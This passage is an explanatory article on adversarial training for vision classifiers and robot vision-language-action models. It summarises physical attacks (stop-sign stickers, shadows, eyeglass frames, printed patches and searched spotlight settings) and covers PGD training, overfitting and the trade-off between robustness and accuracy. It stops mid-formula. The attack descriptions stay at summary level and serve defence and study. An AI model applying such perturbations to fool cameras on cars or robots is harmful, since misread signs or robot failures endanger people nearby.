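# Adversarial training against physical-world attacks: limits, costs and variants that leave chosen features unperturbed

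## What counts as a physical-world perturbation, and how is resistance to one measured?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. Engineers alter the training inputs to raise the model's error as much as possible within set limits, and train the model on the altered inputs. Researchers developed the method mainly on digital images, against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. People who want to mislead the camera on a car or a robot arm seldom have that access, but they can put a sticker on a road sign or shine a coloured lamp on a workbench. These changes look very different from faint pixel noise.

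### Classifiers and adversarial examples

The simplest model to attack is an image classifier, a program that takes an image's pixels and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. For road signs, the list might include "stop" and "speed limit 45". Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to lower its loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which for one image equals −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. A stop sign that gets 0.9 for "stop" has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gets 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. An attacker leaves the classifier unchanged and alters the image to raise the loss.

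An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still judge it correctly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers get adversarial examples wrong far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

A physical perturbation is a change made to the scene, which reaches the model only through a camera, whereas a digital perturbation is a change made directly to the stored image. Kurakin and his co-authors altered images digitally, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to the classifier. With a one-step attack, printing and photographing undid 61.1% of the successful alterations when no colour value had changed by more than 2 out of 255, but only 12.5%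 when the limit was 16. With an attack that builds up a finer pattern over many small steps, they undid 72.2% even at a limit of 16, because printers and cameras destroy fine patterns. Each setting used 102 randomly chosen images, so the percentages are rough.

The survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces the difference between physical and digital perturbations to two extra steps. Someone has to manufacture the perturbation, and a camera then has to resample it from the real scene, with detail lost at both steps. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that standard digital methods do not consistently fool classifiers in the physical world because of viewpoint shifts and camera noise. The paper therefore searches for a single perturbation that works across many simulated views at once, and most later physical attacks do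 something similar.

### The stop sign

The best-known physical attack used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, arranged them to look like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring, and wanted the classifier to answer "speed limit 45". They list what such a change must survive:

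- Distance and angle vary continuously as a car approaches. The light and the weather change too, and there may be dirt on the lens or on the sign.
- The attacker controls the sign and nothing behind it, whereas a digital attack usually alters the background as well.
- The change must be large enough for the camera to register it.
- A printer can produce only some colours, and it reproduces those with some error.

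The team first photographed the stickered sign in the laboratory from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. Their first classifier, trained on American signs, classified it as "speed limit 45" in every photograph. They then filmed the sign with a phone fixed to a car as they drove towards it at up to 20 miles an hour, and tested every tenth frame. The stickers succeeded in 84.8% of these frames. Against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, a similar set of stickers produced the target label, "speed limit 80", from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

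These rates are high, but fifteen positions make a small sample. Even if they had been independent trials, 15 successes out of 15 would not rule out a true rate as low as 82% at the usual 95% level. The researchers also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had when they designed the stickers. With a looser, partly random crop the attack was weaker but still serious, and the first classifier gave the intended answer 70% of the time and some wrong answer, intended or not, 90% of the time.

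### Region, light and surface

Physical attacks can be sorted by whether they change a bounded region of the scene, its illumination, or the whole surface of an object. This matters for defence because training against an attack means imitating its effect on the pixels.

Stickers perturb only **a region** of the target, as do patches, which are usually regular printed shapes. In an early case from 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames to defeat face recognition. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a survey, says the frames covered about 6.5% of the pixels of the face image. Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), gives their rate of escaping recognition as over 80%.

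Patches also work on robots. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the red ball in the bin", into robot movements. The VLA models studied in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) also take in the robot's own state, and they output movements 50 steps at a time. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, was mounted in a robot arm's workspace, facing its overhead camera. The patch touched neither the robot nor the objects it was handling.

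Region attacks that work in simulation can also fail to show an effect in physical tests. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs to mislead cameras almost directly overhead. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 patches to measure which colours their printer could produce, and they limited each decal to the size of a real flat panel. Altitude also limited the decals, because at the resolution they assumed, each image pixel spanned about seven of a decal's smallest elements in a row, and the camera averaged away any pattern finer than a pixel. Their test with printed decals detected no effect. However, its upper bound on the success rate was 0.133, which is above the simulated rate of 0.121, so the test was too weak to show whether the simulation was right.

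Some attacks change the illumination without touching the object. Projectors and laser beams can cause misclassification, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, caused it with only a triangular shadow across a traffic sign. In simulation, their shadows fooled classifiers on 98.23% of the images in an American test set and 90.47% in a German one. With real shadows and a moving camera, the classifier was wrong over 95% of the time. Attacks that add light can fade when the surroundings are bright, as Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*.

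Describing colour by hue, saturation and value (HSV) makes the effects of lighting easier to follow. Hue is a colour's angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. Saturation is how intense the colour is, from grey to vivid, and value is its brightness. Red and pink have similar hues and differ mostly in saturation, while a red ball in a dark corner keeps its hue but has a lower value.

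Shadows act mostly on brightness. Zhong's team checked this on 400 photographs, using a colour space with one channel for lightness and two for colour. Lightness in the shaded areas averaged 0.43 of its level outside them, while the two colour channels stayed at 0.99 and 0.90. A coloured lamp, by contrast, can shift hue, saturation and value all at once. Watanabe and colleagues describe their spotlight attack with six numbers: these three values for the lamp, its intensity, its height and the width of its beam.

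**The whole surface.** Eykholt's team also printed complete signs as posters, with a faint pattern across the entire face. The stop-sign poster produced the intended wrong answer in every stationary and drive-by test against the first classifier. A right-turn sign with only its arrow altered did so from 11 of 15 positions. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), Irshad, Lee and colleagues trained an image generator to imitate ageing, using photographs of clean and damaged signs. They then searched the kinds of damage it could draw (rust, cracks, fading, dirt) for those that mislead a classifier. Such damage stays until someone repairs or replaces the sign.

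Irshad's group divides attacks more coarsely, into those that alter the object and those that only shine light on it. Guesmi's survey adds attacks on the camera itself, such as using sound to disturb its sensor. These fall outside the three groups above because they leave the scene unchanged.

### The perturbation set and the norm bound

Resistance can be defined only relative to a perturbation set Δ, which contains all the alterations that an attacker, or a training procedure imitating one, may make. An attack on an image x with correct class y succeeds when it finds some δ in Δ for which the classifier's answer on x + δ is not y. Researchers try to choose Δ so that y stays the correct answer for every x + δ, because otherwise an attack could succeed by turning a stop sign into a picture of something else.

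For digital attacks, the set of allowed perturbations is nearly always defined by a norm bound, a limit on the size of the pixel change. Of the three common norms, L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images as lists of numbers, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses an L∞ limit of 8/255 for small images. Each of a pixel's three colour values, which run from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8, but every pixel may change. People barely notice a change of that size.

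The stop-sign stickers fall far outside this set. White stickers on red paint raise the green and blue values of the pixels they cover by well over 100 steps and leave the rest of the sign unchanged. An L0 bound suits the eyeglass frames better, letting at most 6.5% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or about 3,300, take any colour. It fits a shadow badly, because a shadow can cover much of the sign and darkens everything under it by nearly the same proportion.

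A physical perturbation set can be described as a list of settings. Zhong's shadow has six coordinates for the corners of a triangle and one number for the shadow's depth. Eykholt's stickers have a fixed outline and a choice of printable colours inside it. Such a set can have few settings and still allow very large pixel changes. The attacker does not choose the viewing conditions, so a serious test has to vary them. *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artefacts and sensing noise as sources of variation. Wang and colleagues dropped the small norm bound from their definition of a physical adversarial example and instead required the result to look natural to people, so it may be visible but not conspicuous. This requirement is sensible but much harder to check than a limit of 8 steps in pixel value.

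### Measures of resistance

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model gets it right despite everything the attack tries, so an image the model already gets wrong counts as a failure in both measures. The attack success rate measures how often the attack succeeds, but authors calculate it in different ways.

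Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly before any attack. An attack on all 100 then makes 36 of those 90 answers wrong, and the 10 that were already wrong stay wrong.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 54 of 100 | 54% |
| Attack success rate, over images the model first got right | 36 of 90 | 40% |
| Attack success rate, over all images | 46 of 100 | 46% |

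Eykholt's team counts only images that the classifier gets right without the stickers, which gives 36 of 90, or 40%. Zhong's team divides by every image in the test set, and Guesmi's survey by every adversarial example. Either rule gives 46% if the 10 images that were wrong from the start count as successes, and 36% if they do not. If the attacker wanted the answer "speed limit 45" and got it for 27 of the 36 images misclassified because of the stickers, the rate falls to 27 of 90, or 30%. In the German-sign test above, the stickers failed to produce the target answer from three positions, but at one of those the classifier answered "keep right", which is also an unsafe reading of a stop sign.

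With Eykholt's way of counting, and any wrong answer as a success, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. A clean accuracy of 0.9 and an attack success rate of 0.4 give a robust accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Readers can therefore learn little about how often the system works from an attack success rate reported without the clean accuracy.

Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper bound on the true value. The definition covers every alteration in the perturbation set, but for most models nobody can check them all, so researchers run an attack and count the failures it finds. A weak attack finds fewer failures and makes the model look more robust than it is. To address this, Croce and colleagues run four different attacks in sequence and invite outsiders to submit stronger ones. Physical tests have the same weakness and fewer trials, since each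 trial requires a print, a camera position or a run of the robot.

For a robot, the usual counterpart of clean accuracy is the benign success rate, the share of tasks it completes when nobody interferes. The printed patch in the robot workspace cut success on one task from 72% to 12%, and on another from 58% to 8%. The robot already failed 28% of its attempts at the first task without the patch, so measuring the patch's effect as 100 minus 12 would wrongly include those failures.

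In robot tests, a model's success rate also depends on how hard the attacker searches. Watanabe's group tested an undefended VLA model in simulation on a standard set of tasks. Its success rate was 81.2% under ordinary lighting, 15.4% under a spotlight with randomly chosen settings, and 0% when a search program picked the spotlight settings to do the most harm.

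## How does adversarial training work, and what does it cost to run?

Adversarial training runs a search like the one that found the worst spotlight settings before each adjustment of the model during training. Researchers had trained on adversarial examples since 2014, but most later work builds on the formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017).

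### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights, the model's internal numbers, that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Mądry's team replaced that goal with a different one:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is all the model's weights, x is an input such as an image, and y is its correct class. Δ is the perturbation set, and δ is one alteration from it. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy. E is the average over the pairs (x, y) that will occur when the model is used, which engineers approximate in practice with the average over the training set.

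In the formula's inner maximum, the attacker searches for the alteration δ that makes the loss on an image as large as possible while the weights stay fixed. In the outer minimum, the engineer chooses weights that keep the average of those worst losses low. Every change to the weights can change which alteration is worst, so the program has to search again for each new batch of images.

Training only on altered images lowers accuracy on unaltered ones, so some engineers minimise a weighted sum of the losses on both. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) weights the loss on altered images by σ and the loss on unaltered images by 1 − σ. Setting σ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives the pure min-max objective.

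### The worst alteration of a linear model

The inner problem is easy to solve by hand for a linear model. For example, a classifier with two inputs and weights (2, −1) computes its score as 2 times the first input minus the second, and it answers "class A" when the score is positive. For an input that belongs to class A, the score is also the margin, which is how far the score is on the correct side of zero. The class A input (0.5, 0.2) has a margin of 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

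Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1. Lowering the first input by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.2, and raising the second by 0.1 reduces it by another 0.1. The margin falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, to 0.5. This is the largest possible drop, because each input has moved as far as allowed in the harmful direction. In general, the largest drop in margin is the bound multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

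That sum grows with the number of inputs, which is why tiny changes to an image can matter. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight had a size of 0.01 and pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, changing each value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score would reduce it by about 0.96. Random noise within the same bound would typically shift the score by about 0.01, because the changes mostly cancel out.

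Training on the altered input changes the weights differently from ordinary training. With logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) and a learning rate of 1, one update on the unaltered input (0.5, 0.2) gives weights of about (2.155, −0.938). One update on the altered input (0.4, 0.3) gives (2.151, −0.887). If the attacker then finds the new worst case for each model, the remaining margin is 0.581 after the ordinary update and 0.594 after the adversarial one. The difference is small after one update, but a training run takes many thousands of updates.

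### One training step

A neural network's loss does not rise in a straight line, so the direction that raises it most at the original image may do little to raise it farther from that image. Mądry and colleagues therefore approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recalculates the direction at each one. A training step on one batch of images goes as follows.

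1. The program picks a random starting alteration δ for each image from inside the perturbation set.
2. It runs the altered image forward through the network to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient, which tells it for each colour value whether an increase would raise or lower the loss. It moves every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It pulls any value that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest allowed one. This is the projection. Steps 2 and 3 repeat K times.
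4. It treats the final altered image as an ordinary training image with its correct class y, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 replace δ with Π[δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y))], where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image and Π is the projection onto Δ. The update uses only the sign of the gradient because, as in the linear example, when each value has its own limit, the most harmful change shifts every value by the full amount allowed.

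For colour images, Mądry's group let each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and used seven steps of 2. Suppose a value starts at 120, so it can range from 112 to 128, and increasing it always raises the loss. If the random start puts it at 117, five steps take it to 127. The sixth would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128, where it stays.

It is not obvious that step 4 lowers the min-max objective, since the weight update does not account for how the worst alteration changes with the weights. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, the gradient at the true worst alteration still gives a direction that lowers the objective. However, the theorem's conditions do not quite hold for neural networks, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Mądry's group relied instead on the observation that the loss on altered images fell steadily during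 training.

They also checked whether PGD tends to miss much worse alterations. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that a model trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients, though they acknowledged that isolated, much worse alterations could still exist.

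### What the search costs

A forward pass computes the loss and a backward pass computes the gradient. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch. PGD training with K steps needs K of each to search for the perturbation and one more of each to update the weights, or K + 1 in all. With seven steps, training takes about 8 times as much computation as ordinary training. With ten steps it takes about 11 times as much, so a model that normally trains in one day would take about 11 days.

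The network may also have to be larger. When Mądry's group trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks could learn the task from unaltered images. Their main network for colour photographs was ten times wider than the standard one. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) confirms that larger networks typically reach substantially higher robust accuracy under the same training. One response is to train a large robust network and use its answers to teach a smaller one.

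### Cheaper searches

The obvious way to reduce computation is to set K to 1. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full allowed size ε, giving x + ε · sign(∇L). For a linear model, this step produces the worst alteration within the bound. For a network, it is a good approximation only if the loss is nearly linear within the bound, which is more likely when ε is small. Training with FGSM takes two forward and backward passes per batch, whatever the size of the network.

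"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs no separate backward pass to alter the image. The pass that computes the gradient for the weights also yields the gradient for the image, with almost no extra computation. The method updates the weights and the image together, and it repeats each batch several times so that the alteration builds up. If it repeats each batch eight times and makes an eighth as many passes over the data, it takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

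"Fast" adversarial training, which Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed in 2020, returns to a single step but starts from a random point in the perturbation set.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty such methods on the same small network, with the same training schedule and no extra data. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a bound of 8/255. The test attack is AutoAttack, the sequence of four attacks that RobustBench uses.

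| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Single step (FGSM) | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| "Free" | 44.3% | 33 minutes |
| "Fast" (single step from a random start) | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| LIET, a single-step method from 2025 | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

LIET came within half a percentage point of the best multi-step result and took 37% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, it was level with multi-step training (19.9% against 19.8%) and took 40% as long. Faster methods can need more memory, though. On Tiny-ImageNet, one single-step method needed 21 gigabytes of graphics memory, while PGD training needed about 4.5.

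Some of the methods are also less reliable than their averages suggest. The three "fast" runs on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for PGD with averaged weights. The 37.3% for plain FGSM is a favorable figure, because the benchmark keeps the version of each model that did best against PGD on a held-out set of images. The version at the end of the run can be far worse.

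### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter also identified the main hazard of single-step training, catastrophic overfitting, in which a model abruptly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack used in training.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse on CIFAR-10. With plain FGSM training, accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass over the training data). Pan then repeated the training, saving the model at short intervals, and found that over one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. An engineer who tracked only clean accuracy and accuracy against the training attack would have missed the collapse.

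The collapse happens because the model can fit the training attack without becoming robust. A single step of fixed size always lands at the edge of the allowed range, so the network can learn to classify images correctly there while still misclassifying those with smaller changes. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a collapsed model with single steps of various sizes. It did well against steps of 6/255 but badly against steps of 2/255, although smaller changes should be easier to resist. PGD finds these errors by taking several smaller steps. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early sign of the problem: before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it.

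A weak test can miss the collapse. When Pan tested the model with a PGD attack of only three small steps, robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86% just as the ten-step attack was defeating the model. Researchers call this gradient masking. The model's gradients no longer point towards inputs it misclassifies, so an attack that follows them for only a few steps fails.

Pan also asked why further training does not repair the damage. During training he kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. He then measured training loss and robustness along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value, while the model lost 69–77% of its robustness. Training follows the slope of the loss, and the loss was nearly flat along this line, so there was little to push the weights back. The measurements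 are convincing for this setting, but Pan describes his mathematical account of the drift as informal.

Most remedies change the attack or add a penalty to the loss. Some add more random noise, some penalise gradients that change direction too quickly, and some adjust the step size during training. Teymourian's group adjusts the step size, using a warning signal that takes almost no extra compute. They compare the image gradient from the attack with the image gradient from the weight update. The two gradients are similar if the loss is nearly linear between the points where they are computed, and they diverge if the loss has begun to distort. In one run, the similarity began to drop about 50 batches before a visible gap opened between accuracy against PGD and accuracy against FGSM.

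Pan's remedy is to restore the averaged weights whenever accuracy against PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. He tested this reset on a single-step method that, without it, collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10 and averaged 29.1% robust accuracy. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed and robust accuracy averaged 50.45%, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights. Each run with the reset took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

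This result warrants caution. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In one controlled comparison, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 triggered the reset an epoch too late, and robust accuracy ended at 7.9% instead of 50.6%. The reset did not work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights drifted too. One run of the underlying method collapsed while its accuracy against PGD on the held-out images stayed high, so the monitor would not have detected it.

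### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is slower than catastrophic overfitting and also affects multi-step training. Late in a run, the loss on altered training images keeps falling while accuracy on altered images the model has never seen gets worse. Rice and colleagues described it in 2020. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust accuracy declines gradually in robust overfitting but drops quickly to almost nothing in catastrophic overfitting. It attributes both to the model no longer using features that several classes share.

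*Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises theoretical work showing that robust learning can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models of data. The network has to classify every point in a box around each training image correctly, which is a much stricter requirement than classifying the image alone, and it can meet that requirement on the training images by memorising them.

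The usual remedies are to average the weights over the course of training, and either to stop early or to keep the version of the model that did best on held-out images. Neither fully solves the problem. Pan and Yao selected the best version of each model with and without averaging, so their table gives an idea of what averaging adds. It raised the robust accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. It added about one minute to a run of nearly two hours.

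### What the guarantee covers

If the largest loss over the whole perturbation set is small for an image, no alterations in the set can make the model misclassify that image, because none of them can produce a larger loss. This holds for any attack that stays within the set, including attacks not yet invented. Mądry's group presented this as the main advantage of their objective over defences built to stop particular attacks.

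In practice the training gives less than this, because PGD only estimates the maximum, and stronger test attacks find failures it missed. On CIFAR-10, Mądry's network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 93.2% against a single 40-step attack to 89.3% against a 100-step attack with 20 restarts.

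A stronger test can also change which method looks best. In Pan and Yao's comparison, the single-step method LIET beat PGD training with averaged weights by 56.7% to 55.1% when tested with ten-step PGD, but fell behind by 50.0% to 50.5% under AutoAttack. ELLE, another single-step method, averaged 47.2% against 50-step PGD and 32.5% against AutoAttack. The spread between its three runs suggests that one had almost no real robustness but still scored above 30% on the 50-step test.

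The guarantee also covers only perturbations within the set used for training, so it does not extend to changes as large as the stop-sign stickers. Mądry's networks did at least as well against changes smaller than those used in training, but on MNIST their accuracy dropped sharply soon after the test bound exceeded the training bound.

Some attackers have to use one alteration for many images, for instance by putting a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens. Mummadi and colleagues show that such an attacker can never cause a higher average loss than one who chooses a separate alteration for each image from the same set of alterations. Training against separate alterations therefore also covers any shared alteration in that set.

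### Scaling compute and data

Most of the progress since 2017 on the standard test, CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255, has come from larger networks, more images and more computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of a rival approach that builds provable limits into the network, gives the best current result as 74%, up from the 45.8% of Mądry's group. The 74% model trained on 300 million different images, 6,000 times the 50,000 in the original training set, and its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The images came from a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures.

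Bartoldson and colleagues reported the 74% result in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They predicted that robust accuracy under this approach would level off at about 90%, and that closing the remaining gap would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly a billion times the computation used to reach 74%, so scaling the present method will not close that gap.

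Part of the ceiling seems to come from the test itself. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) explains that some of the altered images at this bound also fool people. A change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what such a small picture appears to show, so that the original class is no longer clearly the right answer. The paper also stresses that better generated images make training more efficient, while poor ones limit the gains from extra computation.

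Pan and Yao doubt some of these gains for another reason. With hundreds of millions of generated images, training and test data become harder to separate, so measured robustness may be too high. Their own benchmark therefore forbids extra data. Its best figure of about 50% is not directly comparable with 74%, because the two results differ in data, network size and computation.

Classifiers with provable robustness also appear to get diminishing returns from more training data. They are measured by certified accuracy, the share of images for which researchers can prove that no allowed alteration changes a correct answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites measurements by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models for more than generating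 training images. It also trains the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations, and reports consistent gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet.

Larger models may need less computation for adversarial training relative to their size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation it took to make text classifiers of different sizes resist an attack that searches for misleading words. The target was an attack success rate of 10%, with clean accuracy within 2 percentage points of its starting value. On a spam-filtering task, the computation needed grew as the 0.6 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much.

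Adversarial training took about 0.3% as much computation as the original training for the smallest model, and 0.03% for the largest. These figures are far below the elevenfold increase derived above because the researchers started from a model that had already learned its language skills and trained only the last stage adversarially. The figures also come from text rather than images, and from one task and one training recipe. When the researchers trained against a weaker attack, no model reached the 10% target.

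## Why does adversarial training lower accuracy on unaltered images, and must it?

A model trained to resist small changes usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images. RobustBench lists clean and robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 models, along with one ordinarily trained classifier for comparison. Croce and colleagues publish a similar list for ImageNet. The perturbation bound is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

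| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training by Mądry's group | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust model listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training (ResNet-50) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, most robust model listed (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

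On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk from 7.6 percentage points to 1.1. The second figure favors adversarial training, because the most robust model is a much larger network than the ordinary classifier and was trained on 300 million generated images. An ordinary classifier of the same size, trained on the same images, might well score above the 94.78% used in this comparison.

The ImageNet comparison is fairer when the network stays the same. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, by 12.5 points on unaltered images, even though the bound was only half as large. The adversarially trained Swin-L is more accurate on these images than the ordinarily trained ResNet-50, but it is far bigger, and the list has no ordinarily trained Swin-L to compare it with.

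Test-set photographs are also mostly clear, while outdoor cameras have to work in worse conditions. Croce's group added the heaviest level of artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary classifier got 74.4% of them right, while three adversarially trained ones got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable example, since adversarial training helps on average over the full range of such corruptions. Still, adversarial training can lower accuracy much more in bad conditions than in the good conditions where clean accuracy is measured.

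### A task in which the two goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some of the loss may be unavoidable. They constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it is trained on.

In this task, an input is a list of numbers, called features, and belongs to class A or class B. With probability p, say 0.95, the first feature is +1 for class A and −1 for class B; otherwise the signs are reversed. Each of the other features is only weakly related to the class, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for class A and equally far below zero for class B.

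Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with centres at +0.04 and −0.04. The sign of any one of them gives the right class about 51.6% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 leaves the centre at +0.04 or −0.04 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right class more than 99.99% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore does better by relying on the weak features than on the first feature, which alone gives 95% accuracy.

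Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.08. For an input from class A, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.08, which moves their centres from +0.04 to −0.04. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of class B, so a classifier that averages them is almost always wrong. The change is tiny compared with the noise in each weak feature. It is also far too small to flip the first feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

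Mixing the two strategies does not avoid the problem. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the unaltered inputs in each class. After the attack, 95% of class A inputs have a first feature that points to A and weak features that point to B. The classifier cannot distinguish these from the 5% of unaltered class B inputs whose first feature wrongly points to A. To keep its error rate on class B at 1%, it can answer "A" on at most a fifth of that 5%. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, or 19% of all attacked class A inputs. The other 5% of attacked inputs look like typical members of class B, so answering "A" on those would use up the permitted errors much faster.

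Tsipras's group proved the general version. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − d, robust accuracy is at most

d × p/(1 − p)

against an attacker who can move each feature by at least twice the distance of its centre from zero. With p = 0.95 the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% (d = 0.01) caps robust accuracy at 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% caps it at 76%. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% costs 19 points of robust accuracy. At exactly 95% the cap is also 95%, which the classifier using only the first feature achieves.

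For linear models with features like those above, Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives 95% for both. It lowers clean accuracy by teaching the model to ignore useful information that an attacker can reverse.

Tsipras's group tested whether real images behave like this task by training linear classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As the researchers added more pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell, as in the constructed task. These results may not apply to deep networks trained on photographs, because MNIST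 digits are very simple images and a linear classifier cannot combine pixels into shapes. The constructed task contains only one robust feature, but a deep network might find many in a photograph.

### TRADES and the weight on robustness

Engineers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. The best-known way is TRADES, a training method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. It starts by splitting the failures under attack into two groups:

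robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images the model gets wrong unaltered. Boundary error is the share it gets right unaltered but wrong after some alteration in the perturbation set. These images are too close to the model's decision boundary, the line between one answer and another. In the earlier example of 100 images, the model got 10 wrong unaltered and the attack made it get 36 more wrong, so the robust error of 46% is 10% natural error plus 36% boundary error.

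The RobustBench figures can be split the same way. The model from Mądry's group has a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%. The TRADES model, which uses the same network design, has 15.1% and 31.8%, so its natural error is about 2 points higher and its boundary error about 11 points lower.

The training objective has one term for each kind of error:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in Δ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ]

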